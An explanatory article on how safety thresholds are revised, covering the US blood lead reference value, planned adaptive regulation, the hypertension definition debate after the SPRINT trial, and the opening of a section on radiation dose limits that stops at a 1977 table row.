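# Revising numerical safety thresholds as new evidence arrives

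## What a numerical safety threshold is, and how the limit for lead in blood was revised

A numerical safety threshold is a number at which a rule starts to apply, an action becomes compulsory or an exposure becomes forbidden. Public authorities set thresholds for blood pressure, radiation dose, the strength of buildings and the distance an airliner may fly from an airport, and legislators have recently begun to set them for artificial intelligence. The evidence behind a threshold usually changes over time. Researchers find harm at lower doses than before, instruments improve, or the hazard becomes rarer or more common, and someone then has to decide whether to change the number. A tightening is a revision that requires more protection or covers more cases, and a loosening requires less or covers fewer. Either can raise or lower the number. For example, a lower limit on a pollutant and a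 higher minimum strength for a beam are both tightenings.

Since 1960 the United States has lowered its threshold for lead in children's blood six times, from 60 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL) to 3.5. In 2012, health officials also changed what the threshold meant.

### Four kinds of threshold

An exposure limit sets the maximum allowed amount of something harmful. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets such limits for six common air pollutants and monitors the air to find areas that exceed them.

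A trigger for action is a level at which someone should respond, not a limit on what is allowed. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) says doctors may recommend medication that removes lead from the body when a child's blood lead reaches 45 µg/dL.

A target for acceptable risk is a probability that designers must stay under, such as a maximum yearly chance that a sea wall fails. Engineers use this probability to calculate how high the wall must be.

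A proxy threshold is set on something easy to measure that stands in for the risk. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, described how the EPA's limits on airborne particles came to count only the smaller ones, because studies had tied those most strongly to illness. Size is easy to measure, but chemical make-up or structure may turn out to matter more. AI laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model) also rely on a proxy.

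One number can serve two of these purposes at once, as the particle standard does, and people can confuse them. The lead value of 3.5 is a trigger for action, but a parent who reads it as an exposure limit will conclude that a child with a blood lead level of 3 is safe, which CDC explicitly denies.

### Why the number is sharp when the risk is not

Risk usually rises gradually across a safety threshold. A child with 3.6 µg/dL of lead in their blood is hardly worse off than a child with 3.4, but the CDC recommends a follow-up test only for the first. A fixed threshold lets clinics, laboratories and health departments reach the same decision about the same blood sample without conferring. Inspectors can also enforce it, and companies can plan around it.

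Some laws set no numerical threshold. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), reports that participants at a 2016 IRGC conference contrasted British traffic law, which requires cyclists to take due care and leaves the meaning of care open to reinterpretation, with the more detailed American rules. A rule about due care has no figure to revise, but people subject to it know less precisely what it requires.

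Regulators usually set the limit below the level at which they expect harm, and that gap is the margin of safety. If workers first fall ill at 50 units of some fume, a limit of 5 leaves a tenfold margin to cover people more sensitive than the workers studied, measurement errors, and effects that nobody has looked for yet. In engineering, the margin may be extra material. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told the same conference that regulators once required extra metal in cast parts because they were unsure how castings behaved. Engineers now understand casting well and the extra metal serves no purpose, but the requirement remains. Morgan warned that a similar rule for 3D-printed metal parts would cancel many of the benefits of printing them.

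A margin of this kind needs a starting point, a level at which harm begins. For lead in children, nobody has found one.

### The blood lead series

Small amounts of lead can harm a child's developing brain, and some of the effects are permanent. American children take it in mostly from old paint and dust, contaminated soil and lead pipes. Ruckart, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value*, listed the successive official definitions:

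| Level (µg/dL) | Period | What officials called it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1960 to 1970 | No term recorded |
| 40 | 1970 to 1975 | Undue or increased absorption |
| 30 | 1975 to 1985 | The same until 1978, then "elevated" |
| 25 | 1985 to 1991 | Elevated level |
| 10 | 1991 to 2012 | Level of concern |
| 5 | 2012 to 2021 | Reference value |
| 3.5 | Since 2021 | Reference value |

Ruckart and colleagues attribute the revisions to new clinical and scientific evidence and better laboratory technology. Exposure also fell over the same decades. In 1976–1980, children aged one to five had a geometric mean blood lead level (an average less distorted by a few very high readings) of 15.2 µg/dL. By 2011–2016 it was down to 0.83. A typical small child in the late 1970s therefore had about half the level then called elevated, and more than four times the level that prompts a follow-up today.

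### From a level of concern to a percentile

Until 2012, a child's blood lead result of 10 micrograms per deciliter or more was called a "level of concern", a term CDC no longer uses, according to its *Blood Lead Reference Value*. The term suggested that a result of 9 was no cause for concern. By 2012, the evidence pointed to neurological, cardiovascular, immune and hormonal effects below 10, and CDC's advisory committee on lead poisoning recommended a new basis for the threshold.

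The committee proposed a reference value equal to the 97.5th percentile of blood lead among American children aged one to five, the level that 2.5% of them reach or exceed. The data come from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which examines a representative sample of the US population in two-year cycles. CDC combines the two latest cycles to calculate the percentile. The 2007–2010 cycles gave a value of 5 µg/dL. The committee also recommended that CDC repeat the calculation every four years.

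A number set in this way falls whenever exposure falls, even if nothing new is learned about the toxicity of lead. If every child's blood lead dropped by 30%, the percentile would also drop by 30%, from 5 to 3.5 µg/dL, and the same 2.5% of children would be above it. Between updates the number stays fixed, so fewer children exceed it as exposure falls. According to *Lead in the Blood of Children*, a federal statistics page, 29.6% of children living in poverty had 3.5 µg/dL or more in 1999–2004, and 1.7% did in 2017–March 2020. The next update then lowers the number to the level that separates the top 2.5% of children from the rest.

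The number of children at or above the limit should therefore stay about the same from one update to the next. *Lead poisoning now affects 1 in 38 children* (Contemporary Pediatrics, 2013) reported that about 535,000 children, or 2.6%, had blood lead levels of 5 µg/dL or more in 2007–2010. CDC expected a similar number to be at or above 3.5 µg/dL after the 2021 update, so it expected national costs to change little.

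For a child with 4 µg/dL, the 2021 revision was a tightening. Doctors who would previously have done nothing were now advised to look for the source of the lead, counsel the family about calcium and iron, and test again. But the formula holds the share of children above the line constant, so the count would never reach zero, however much exposure fell. If exposure rose across the country, the percentile would rise with it, and the rule would loosen as more children were harmed. The calculation itself does not prevent this, although a committee could refuse to adopt the higher figure.

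The 2021 update took nine years instead of four. By then a new body, the Lead Exposure and Prevention Advisory Committee, had taken over the advisory role under a 2016 statute. It set up a working group in 2020 and voted unanimously for 3.5 on 14 May 2021, based on the 2015–2018 survey data. The health secretary and CDC agreed, and the new value took effect on 28 October.

Ruckart and colleagues noted that federal proficiency rules still allowed a blood lead result to be off by 4 µg/dL, which is more than the new reference value. CDC reviewed laboratory performance and concluded that the available tests could reliably measure levels of 3.5 µg/dL and above. Even so, some laboratories might have to buy instruments, validate new tests and repeat more samples.

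### Whether a percentile can stand for safety

A percentile shows how a child's blood lead level compares with other children's, but it does not measure harm. Had CDC used this method in the late 1970s, the reference value would have been above 15 µg/dL, because the typical child's level was already that high. Even if every child were being harmed, 97.5% would still fall below the reference value.

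CDC does not dispute this. It says the reference value is neither a health-based standard nor a toxicity threshold, and warns that a child below it may still be harmed. It defends the value on the grounds that nobody has identified a safe level, so it would be false to call any lower value safe. A percentile at least directs staff and money to the children with the most lead in their blood.

Recent evidence supports the premise of that defence. George Wehby of the University of Iowa linked the birth certificates and early lead tests of up to 305,256 children born between 1989 and 2010 to their later mathematics and reading scores at school. He compared the effect of one extra microgram below 3.5 with its effect above 3.5. HealthDay (2025) reported that children with higher lead levels had lower scores throughout the school grades. The study is observational, and children from poorer households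 tend to have both more lead and lower scores, so it is better evidence that harm continues at low levels than of how large the harm is.

The defence explains why CDC gave up a threshold meant to mark harm. It explains less well why CDC chose the 97.5th percentile over the 95th or 90th, since toxicology gives no reason to prefer any of them. That choice amounts to a judgement about how many children the follow-up services should take on, and authorities differ on it. States set their own action levels. The health department in Monroe County, New York, still uses a threshold of 5 µg/dL, so a child there with 4 µg/dL is above the national reference value but below the county's. The department tested 14,556 children in 2025 and found 217 above its threshold, down from 299 the year before, according to WXXI News' *Fewer Monroe County children had elevated levels of lead in their blood* (2026).

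In 2017, the US housing department wrote CDC's percentile method into its definition of an elevated blood lead level for children under six, according to a later department notice reposted by Publicnow (2024). The percentile, which CDC offers as a screening guide, therefore has legal effect in federal housing rules.

### The lead programme in 2025 and 2026

The reference value depends on the people who run the lead programme and the survey, and in 2025 the US health department dismissed some from each group.

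The cuts of April 2025 removed CDC's entire childhood lead branch while it was helping Milwaukee with lead in the city's public schools. CNN (2025) reported that CDC then had to refuse Milwaukee's request for specialists. At the end of May the programme was not operating and its 26 staff were on administrative leave, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2025). A spokesperson told CBS News that the department intended to continue the work inside a proposed Administration for a Healthy America. Instead, the department rehired the whole lead team on 11 June. Congress did not create the new administration in its 2026 funding law (National Law Review's *McDermott+ Check-Up*, 2026).

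In October 2025, the department laid off the staff who plan the NHANES survey and began calling them back within days, according to Axios' *HHS recalls laid-off health statistics staff* (2025). Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lead exposure disparities persist among young children in U.S* describes the survey as shut down that month, but NutraIngredients' *HHS brings back NHANES staff for public health* (2025) reported that the department had withdrawn the layoff notices. Schoendorf and Lau (2026), in *October 2025 Attempted Workforce Reduction Puts US Principal Health Statistics Agency at Risk*, called the cut an attempted one and warned about reduced funding. The reports of a reversal are more specific, so a permanent closure in October is unlikely.

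The smaller sample may be the longer-lasting problem. According to the University of Pennsylvania, the 2021–2023 cycle included only 301 children aged five or under, with a geometric mean blood lead level of 0.53 µg/dL. The top 2.5% of that sample is seven or eight children. Pooling with another cycle helps, but an estimate based on so few readings can change considerably by chance. Brown (2026), in *Eliminating Disparities in Children's Lead Exposure*, asked for a larger sample, with extra children from high-risk groups, and for faster release of the data.

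HealthDay's *Blood Lead Levels Declining Among U.S. Children* (2026) reported that the share of children at or above 3.5 µg/dL was lower in 2021–2023 than in earlier years for every group examined. Recalculating the reference value would therefore probably give a lower number, but in October 2026, five years after the last update, it was still 3.5 µg/dL.

### Planned adaptation

A four-year timetable tied to a national survey is an attempt at what McCray and colleagues call planned adaptation, in which a rule includes arrangements for producing new evidence and revising the rule in response. Under their definition, the authority must commit in advance to re-examining the policy from scratch, and somebody must make a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-examination. Rewriting a rule after a disaster does not qualify, even if the changes are sensible.

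The three researchers wanted to know how often US regulators do this. They began with a report for the American Bar Association on a 1992 presidential order that had told every agency to review its rules. The report covered nearly 40 agencies, and the researchers found eleven usable cases in it. They found twelve more by asking officials and administrative lawyers, then added nine government-wide initiatives, for a total of 32. Most were in environment, health and safety.

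The researchers then checked whether each initiative had happened and had addressed the substance of existing rules. More than half did not meet both conditions. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that anyone had kept them. They also found no evidence that the Federal Aviation Administration had carried out its plan to invite the public to nominate the agency's three worst rules.

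In some of the remaining cases, officials altered or abolished rules but made no concerted effort to find out what the rules had done. In others, officials learned what their rules had done but did not change them. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used a study to adjust a rule.

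The five programmes that survived were the EPA's air quality standards, air accident investigation, monitoring of marketed drugs, and two sets of nutritional requirements, one for people and one for animals.

The air quality programme came closest to the ideal. Congress required the EPA to review the science behind each standard every five years. EPA researchers summarise the evidence and an outside committee checks the summary before policy officials consider whether to recommend a new number. For particles, Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews. The EPA first measured all suspended particles, then those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5, so the reviews changed the proxy as well as the limit. The agency often missed its deadlines, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders. Across the six pollutants,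 some reviews tightened a standard and others relaxed one.

All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide what to do about it. In accident investigation, this separation followed in-flight cargo door failures on some DC-10 airliners. Critics accused the aviation regulator, among others, of resisting the investigators' recommendations, and in 1975 Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board independent. McCray and colleagues found that, in the cases whose origins they traced, the pressure for such arrangements came from outside the agency that wrote the rules.

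The researchers called their survey preliminary and acknowledged that they had looked for cases informally and that a review they failed to confirm may still have taken place. They counted drug monitoring, though they described the long-standing version of it as weak because it gave busy doctors little reason to report side effects. The count of five is rough, and a stricter reading would make it smaller.

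The lead reference value was introduced two years after the survey. It has the advance commitment, the regular supply of data, and an advisory committee separate from the officials who decide. But each update uses NHANES data on how much lead children have in their blood. The calculation does not use evidence of lead's effects on them, such as Wehby's, whereas the EPA's reviews focus mainly on evidence of harm.

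### The costs of revising too seldom and too often

A rule that nobody revisits gradually stops matching the facts. It may protect people less than officials suppose, or cost more than it is worth. McCray and colleagues add that once everyone treats a decision as permanent, nobody has much reason to fund research that might overturn it, so the original guess goes unexamined. IRGC's *A short introduction to 'Planned Adaptive Regulation'* (2015) describes how such a rule tends to grow steadily more out of date until high costs or a crisis force an abrupt overhaul.

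Frequent revision also causes problems. Companies put off investment when they cannot tell what the rules will be, and they suspect that each review will only tighten the rule. A requirement that may soon disappear is also hard to enforce. Agency officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered work on new rules, let alone old ones. An agency that often changes its mind may also look weak or open to political pressure. At the 2016 conference, Kenneth Oye said regulators also worry that shifting numbers will seem arbitrary and strengthen calls for deregulation.

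The balance depends on how fast knowledge is changing and how much is at stake. McCray and colleagues suggested reserving planned adaptation for cases with major factual uncertainty or very large costs and benefits. A published timetable makes revisions less surprising, and a sunset clause, under which a rule lapses unless renewed, makes the review harder to skip. Regulators can also change a threshold in stages as they gain experience, as aviation authorities did when they let twin-engine airliners fly farther from the nearest airport.

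## The blood pressure that counts as hypertension

CDC sets its threshold at a percentile, so roughly the same share of children are above it after every update. Blood pressure guidelines use a fixed number, so a committee that lowers it gives millions of people a diagnosis even though their health hasn't changed. American cardiologists lowered the number in November 2017, largely because of one trial. The main American body of family doctors and the European cardiologists knew about the same trial but kept the old number.

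A blood pressure reading gives two pressures in millimetres of mercury (mm Hg), written together as in 140/90. The first, systolic pressure, is the peak as the heart contracts, and the second, diastolic pressure, is the low point as it relaxes between beats. Hypertension is the diagnosis for pressure that stays at or above a set level. In observational studies, the risk of heart disease and stroke rises steadily from a systolic pressure of about 115, with no jump at 130 or 140 to mark where illness begins.

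### From 140 to 150 to 130

Until 2013 the Joint National Committee, an expert panel under the federal National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), set the US threshold for hypertension. The committee's seventh report, in 2003, defined hypertension as 140/90 or above, according to *Impact of the 2017 ACC/AHA hypertension guidelines on antihypertensive prescribing*. The panel for the eighth report was well into its work when the institute handed the job to two professional societies, the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA). A blog post, *New AAFP practice guideline sets blood pressure targets for adults with hypertension* (2022), calls the handover abrupt.

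The panel members published their guideline anyway, in 2014. For most people aged 60 and over, they raised the blood pressure at which doctors should prescribe drugs from 140/90 to 150/90. Randomised trials had shown that older patients benefited from a systolic pressure below 150, but there was little trial evidence on lower goals. Five panel members published a dissent. They considered the evidence too weak to justify raising the goal from 140, and feared that doing so would reverse part of the long fall in deaths from heart disease and stroke.

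The majority and the minority reviewed the same trials but disagreed about the burden of proof. The majority wanted evidence of benefit before asking older people to take more drugs, while the minority wanted evidence that relaxing the existing target was safe before doctors did so.

In 2017, the ACC and AHA published a guideline that lowered the diagnostic threshold to 130/80. They classified 130–139 systolic or 80–89 diastolic as "stage 1 hypertension" and 140/90 or higher as "stage 2". They recommended drug treatment for everyone in stage 2, but in stage 1 only for people who were 65 or older or had cardiovascular disease, diabetes, chronic kidney disease, or a calculated ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 10%. The treatment goal became a pressure below 130/80.

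### The SPRINT trial

In 2007 an NHLBI expert panel said the most important open question about preventing the complications of hypertension in people without diabetes was whether a much lower systolic goal, such as 120, would prevent more illness than the standard one. The institute then sponsored the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (SPRINT) to find out. Between November 2010 and March 2013 investigators at 102 clinics enrolled 9,361 people aged 50 or over with a systolic pressure of 130 to 180. Each also had cardiovascular disease, chronic kidney disease or a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 15% or more, or was at least 75. The investigators excluded anyone with diabetes or a previous stroke. The average participant was 68, and nine in ten already took blood pressure drugs.

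The investigators randomly assigned half the participants to a systolic target under 120 and half to a target under 140. In the under-140 group, doctors aimed for 135 to 139 and cut the dose if a patient's pressure fell below 130 at one visit, or below 135 at two in a row. As a result, some of these patients probably took less medicine than their own doctors would have given them.

After a year, average systolic pressure was 121.4 in the intensive group and 136.2 in the standard group. Patients in the intensive group took an average of 2.8 drugs, compared with 1.8 in the standard group. Even with more medication, more than half of the intensive group stayed above 120.

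The main outcome combined heart attack, other acute coronary syndromes (sudden loss of blood supply to the heart), stroke, acute heart failure and death from cardiovascular causes. Patients and doctors knew who was in which group, but the committee that judged each event did not. The planned average follow-up was five years. In August 2015, after the difference between the groups had crossed a statistical boundary at two consecutive checks, the independent monitoring board recommended telling investigators and participants the results. The institute's director agreed, and intensive treatment ended early, after a median follow-up of 3.26 years.

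| Outcome | Target under 120 (4,678 people) | Target under 140 (4,683 people) | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | 243 (1.65% a year) | 319 (2.19% a year) | 0.75 (0.64–0.89) |
| Heart failure | 62 | 100 | 0.62 (0.45–0.84) |
| Heart attack | 97 | 116 | 0.83 (0.64–1.09) |
| Stroke | 62 | 70 | 0.89 (0.63–1.25) |
| Cardiovascular death | 37 | 65 | 0.57 (0.38–0.85) |
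| Death from any cause | 155 | 210 | 0.73 (0.60–0.90) |

A hazard ratio compares event rates in two groups, so 0.75 means a rate one quarter lower. If the confidence interval includes 1, chance could explain the difference. Most of the benefit came from fewer cases of heart failure and fewer deaths, and the trial did not show a reduction in heart attacks or strokes on their own.

The number needed to treat is one divided by the difference in risk. In the intensive group, 243 of 4,678 people (5.19%) had a main-outcome event, compared with 319 of 4,683 (6.81%) in the standard group. The difference is 1.62 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.0162 is about 62. The investigators reported 61, and 90 for preventing one death. So about 61 people like these had to pursue the lower target for a little over three years to prevent one cardiovascular event.

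Serious adverse events overall were about equally common, affecting 38.3% of the intensive group and 37.1% of the standard group. The groups differed more in serious adverse events that the investigators considered possibly or definitely related to the treatment, which affected 220 people in the intensive group and 118 in the standard group. Dangerously low blood pressure and fainting were more common with the lower target, but injurious falls were not. Acute kidney injury or failure was a serious adverse event for 193 people in the intensive group and 117 in the standard group, or one additional case for every 61 people treated. Almost exactly as many people had to be treated to prevent one cardiovascular event, though the two outcomes are not equally serious. The investigators thought the kidney effects might be reversible and saw no evidence of substantial permanent injury, but they could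 not exclude it.

### From the trial's readings to the clinic's

SPRINT staff seated each patient, allowed five minutes of quiet rest and averaged three readings from an automatic device. At many clinics, they also left the patient alone in the room. Few ordinary appointments leave time for this. Infobae's *Niveles más bajos y tratamiento precoz* (2026) reports that the International Society of Hypertension (ISH) warned in its 2026 guideline that casual readings tend to run higher than the true value.

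Suppose a patient's hurried clinic reading is 8 points higher than SPRINT's method would give. A doctor who adds drugs until the clinic reading falls below 120 will bring the patient's pressure below 112 by SPRINT's method, well under the intensive group's average of about 121. The error can also lead to a wrong diagnosis, since a clinic reading of 134 would be 126 by SPRINT's method, which is not hypertension even by the American definition.

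The ISH had long handled this by setting a different threshold for each measurement method. *Hypertension*, a summary of the society's 2020 guideline for family doctors, defines the same condition as 140/90 for a reading in a clinic, 135/85 at home and 130/80 for the average from a device worn for 24 hours. The 2026 edition makes standardised home measurement the main method where it is available, and bb.lv's *Новые нормы артериального давления* (2026) reports that the edition's target of under 130/80 applies only to standardised readings, whether in the clinic, at home or from a daytime monitor. A blood pressure threshold is incomplete without a measurement procedure, so a committee that adopts a trial's threshold also needs to adopt its procedure.

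### Why a treatment target does not settle the diagnosis

SPRINT tested how far doctors should lower blood pressure in older people at high risk, most of whom were already taking drugs for it. Its results don't directly apply to a healthy 35-year-old with a reading of 132/78, whom the 2017 guideline classes as having hypertension.

The difference matters because the number of people who must be treated to prevent one event rises as their starting risk falls. If the lower target cuts events by a quarter whatever the starting risk, then a group with a quarter of the SPRINT participants' risk needs four times as many people treated to prevent one event, about 244 instead of 61. Side effects may not fall in proportion. Below some level of risk, the harm outweighs the benefit, and that level depends on age, kidney function and many other factors besides blood pressure.

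Still, there is a case for a lower diagnostic threshold that does not depend on drugs. People with stage 1 hypertension are twice as likely as people with normal pressure to have a heart attack or stroke, according to Randall Zusman of Massachusetts General Hospital in Harvard Health's *Reading the current blood pressure guidelines*. A diagnosis may also prompt someone to eat less salt or return for another test. Infobae's *Qué dicen las nuevas guías mundiales sobre hipertensión* (2026) reports that the ISH dropped the older label for this range, "high normal", because many people heard "normal" and did nothing. The society renamed the range "elevated blood pressure" and left the threshold for hypertension at 140/90, so a committee can warn people in this range without diagnosing them with hypertension.

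Michael LeFevre, a family physician who had sat on the 2014 panel, argued in *ACC/AHA Hypertension Guideline* that a threshold and a target for treatment should be based on evidence that treatment reduces cardiovascular risk, weighed against the harms for the individual patient. On that view, a committee has to show both that people at 132 are at greater risk than people at 118 and that treating people at 132 helps them.

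### How many more people had hypertension

In 2011–2014 data from NHANES, the survey behind the lead percentile, 31.9% of US adults had hypertension by the 2003 definition and 45.6% by the 2017 definition. The share for whom the guidelines recommended drugs rose much less, from 34.3% to 36.2%. The 34.3% is higher than the share with hypertension because the 2003 report already recommended drugs from 130/80 for people with diabetes or kidney disease. Under the 2017 guideline, 9.4% of adults had hypertension for which they were advised about diet and exercise but not advised to take a drug.

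These figures depend on the baseline. A second analysis, using 2013–2016 data, compared the 2017 guideline with the looser one of 2014. It estimated that under the 2017 guideline, 31 million more adults had hypertension and 11 million more were advised to take drugs. Another 15.7 million people on treatment met the 2014 goals but not the 2017 ones, so their doctors had reason to prescribe more. The relative increase was largest among adults aged 20 to 39, where the share with hypertension rose from 7.9% to 19.9%.

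Other countries would see similar jumps in hypertension rates if they adopted the American threshold. In South Korea, it would raise the share of adults with hypertension from 30.4% to 49.2%, according to *Blood Pressure Control and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, and 5.6 million people would move from "pre-hypertension" to hypertension.

The second American analysis also estimated that if every adult aged 40 or over reached the stricter 2017 systolic goals, the country would have about 610,000 fewer cardiovascular events and 334,000 fewer deaths a year. Reaching the 2014 goals would prevent 270,000 events and 177,000 deaths. The stricter goals would also cause an estimated 62,000 additional cases of low blood pressure and 79,000 of kidney injury or failure. These figures are upper limits because they assume that everybody reaches the goal. The SPRINT investigators noted that only about half of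 Americans with hypertension had their pressure below even 140/90.

### The bodies that declined to follow

Primary care groups stayed off the ACC/AHA panel because they were concerned about conflicts of interest and about how the panel would write the guideline. One of them, the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), reviewed the finished guideline and refused to endorse it.

The academy objected mostly to the guideline's methods. The guideline contained more than 100 recommendations, but the panel had a systematic review (a structured search and appraisal of all the relevant trials) for only four questions, and that review did not assess the harms of a lower target. Both that review and the academy's own found a possible small reduction in cardiovascular events, but no reduction in deaths, heart attacks or kidney problems. The academy accused the panel of giving SPRINT substantial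 weight and playing down the other trials. It also said that trials stopped early for benefit tend to exaggerate the benefit and under-report the harms, because they stop when the results look best. Finally, it found no evidence that patients do better when doctors use a risk calculator to decide who should have drugs.

The academy also objected to the choice of chair for the guideline panel, because the same person chaired the steering committee of SPRINT, the trial on which the panel based its change to the targets. The panel had dealt with members' ties to industry but not with intellectual conflicts of this kind. It therefore lacked the separation of assessors from decision-makers that McCray and colleagues described.

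David O'Gurek, who chaired the academy's review commission, said the commission had judged the 2014 guideline by the same criteria and found it rigorous, according to AAFP's *Policy and Health Issues in the News* (2017). The academy continued to endorse the 2014 guideline. It had also issued advice with the American College of Physicians for people aged 60 and over, which largely repeated the 2014 thresholds. LeFevre, one of the critics, disclosed that he had helped write the 2014 guideline and advised the academy on science, though he took no part in its decision.

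*The problem with blood pressure guidelines* (2018) noted that the European Society of Cardiology also declined to endorse the American guideline. In 2018 the European societies kept the threshold for hypertension at 140/90. They doubted that readings taken with no staff in the room could be compared with those from earlier trials or their members' clinics.

Some of these objections have good answers. SPRINT's investigators had fixed the stopping rules in advance, and the result barely changed in the final count. NHS's *Final Report of a Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control* gives main-outcome rates of 1.77% a year with intensive treatment and 2.40% with standard treatment, with hazard ratios of 0.73 for the main outcome and 0.75 for death. These figures come from the same shortened trial, so they cannot rule out some exaggeration, but they show that the early result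 was not caused by incomplete records. SPRINT's own report described the fainting and kidney injuries in detail, whatever the guideline's review left out. Intensive treatment also reduced the main outcome by 34% and deaths by 33% among the 2,636 participants aged 75 or over, according to *Review of Blood Pressure Control in Vulnerable Older Adults*.

Critics of SPRINT most often cited ACCORD, a trial that had tested the same two targets in 4,733 people with diabetes and found no significant reduction in its main outcome. SPRINT's investigators replied that ACCORD was half the size and that its result, a 12% reduction, was statistically compatible with one as large as 27%. In their view, the two trials did not conflict, and ACCORD had been too small to detect a benefit. Neither trial's data can resolve the separate complaint about how blood pressure was measured.

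### Later trials and where the guidelines stand now

Three Chinese trials have since found fewer major cardiovascular events with a lower target, so the case for lower targets now depends much less on SPRINT. STEP, published in 2021, enrolled people aged 60 to 80. ESPRIT and BPROAD, both published in 2024, repeated SPRINT's comparison of 120 with 140. ESPRIT included people with diabetes or a previous stroke, whom SPRINT had excluded, and BPROAD enrolled only people with type 2 diabetes. BPROAD's result supports the view that ACCORD was too small. But all three trials, like SPRINT, tested targets for treatment, so they don't change the diagnostic threshold.

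The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline lowered the treatment goal but kept the threshold for diagnosis at 140/90. A new American guideline, published on 14 August 2025, kept its threshold at 130/80. According to the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025), thirteen organisations backed the American guideline, including the American Medical Association and a society of general internists, neither of which had joined in 2017. The American Academy of Family Physicians has still not joined. The International Society of Hypertension presented its update in Dubai on 24 October 2026.

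| Guideline | Name for a systolic pressure of 130–139 | When to start drugs at that level | Usual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Society of Cardiology, 2024 | Elevated | If risk is high and three months of lifestyle change have not been enough | 120–129 systolic |
| ACC/AHA, 2025 | Stage 1 hypertension | At once with a ten-year risk of 7.5% or more, diabetes or kidney disease; otherwise if three to six months of lifestyle change fail | Under 130/80 |
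| ISH, 2026 | Elevated | At once if risk is high; otherwise if three months of lifestyle change fail | Under 130/80, or under 140/90 where resources are limited |

The three now largely agree on treatment. Each recommends a systolic pressure under 130 for most patients on drugs, if they can tolerate it and the health system can deliver it. Each also recommends drugs at pressures below 140 for people at high risk. The ISH's 2020 guideline had set a goal of 140/90 for people over 65. The new one extends the 130/80 goal to many of them, but lets doctors decide case by case for patients who are over 85, frail or near the end of life.

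The guidelines still differ on the name, so a low-risk patient at 134/82 has hypertension in the United States but elevated blood pressure in Spain. An American doctor and one following the ISH's fuller standard of care would still treat this patient in much the same way. Both would recommend changes in diet and exercise, check again after some months, and prescribe a drug if the pressure had not come down.

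The 2025 American guideline also loosened one rule slightly. Since 2017, everyone aged 65 or over with stage 1 hypertension had qualified for drugs on age alone. The American College of Cardiology's *High Blood Pressure Focus of New ACC/AHA Guideline* (2025) explains that the new guideline replaced this rule with a risk cut-off of 7.5%, estimated with a calculator called PREVENT. The old risk cut-off was 10%, but on a different calculator, so the lower number does not by itself make the rule stricter. Sridhar Mangalesh of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine and colleagues applied the new rule to NHANES participants aged 65 to 79. HealthDay's *Risk-Guided Treatment Criteria Alters Eligibility for Stage I HTN Treatment* (2026) reports that 169 of them had untreated stage 1 hypertension and that 156 of those still qualified for drugs at once. The other 13, who represent 11.4% of the group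 (presumably after survey weighting), were all women aged 65 to 68 who did not smoke. They still have the diagnosis, but their doctors now try lifestyle changes first.

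## Radiation dose limits for workers and the public

Radiation limits have been based on calculated risk since the 1970s, even for doses so small that nobody can measure their effects. In 1990, the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, cut its recommended limit for workers by more than half because of a higher estimate of the risk. The United States kept the old limit. In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) again proposed keeping it, and also proposed abolishing a second rule that had held most workers' doses far below that limit.

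### The sievert and the linear no-threshold model

A dose of one gray (Gy) means that each kilogram of tissue has absorbed one joule of energy. Some types of radiation do more damage per joule than others, and some organs develop cancer more readily, so specialists multiply the absorbed dose by weighting factors for both. The result is the effective dose, measured in sieverts (Sv) or thousandths of a sievert (mSv). For X-rays and gamma rays that reach the whole body evenly, one gray equals one sievert. American rules use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 mSv.

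An average American receives about 6.2 mSv a year, half from natural sources and half from medical imaging, according to Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025). One CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis gives about 7.7 mSv.

Large doses kill enough cells to burn the skin or damage an organ. These tissue effects appear only above a certain dose, so regulators can set a limit below it and leave a margin. By contrast, a larger dose makes cancer more likely but no more severe, and nobody has found a dose below which the added risk disappears.

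The linear no-threshold model assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, adds risk equal to the dose multiplied by a fixed coefficient. If 1 Sv adds 5 percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer, then 100 mSv adds 0.5 points and 1 mSv adds 0.005 points.

The main evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose cancer risk rises in proportion to dose down to about 100 mSv. Below that level, any effect is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in cancer rates. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers (those other than blood cancers such as leukaemia). Among 10,000 people who each received 10 mSv, the model predicts five deaths on top of the usual 2,000. The total would commonly vary by 40 in either direction by chance, so a study of that size could neither confirm nor refute the model.

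Critics of the model point out that cells repair damaged DNA. Some infer that small doses are harmless, and others that they are beneficial, an idea called hormesis. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* describes a report of unusually low cancer mortality around Misasa, a Japanese spa known for radioactive radon gas. Six years later, researchers compared residents by the amount of radon in their houses and found no difference in cancer mortality, so something else about the area may explain the first result.

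### From tolerance doses to a calculated risk

The first limits were based on the assumption that workers could tolerate some radiation without injury. In the 1920s, specialists set the allowance at a small fraction of the dose that reddened the skin. In 1934 the ICRP's predecessor recommended a tolerance dose of 0.2 roentgen a day (the roentgen measures X-rays and gamma rays in air), and an American committee chose half that. The limits were later revised because of fears of inherited mutations and leukaemia, and then because of estimates of cancer risk.

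| Year | International limit for workers | Approximate mSv a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 0.2 roentgen a day | 500 |
| 1950 | 0.3 roentgen a week | 150 |
| Late 1950s | Average of 5 rem a year | 50 |
| 1977 | 5 rem in any year | 50 |
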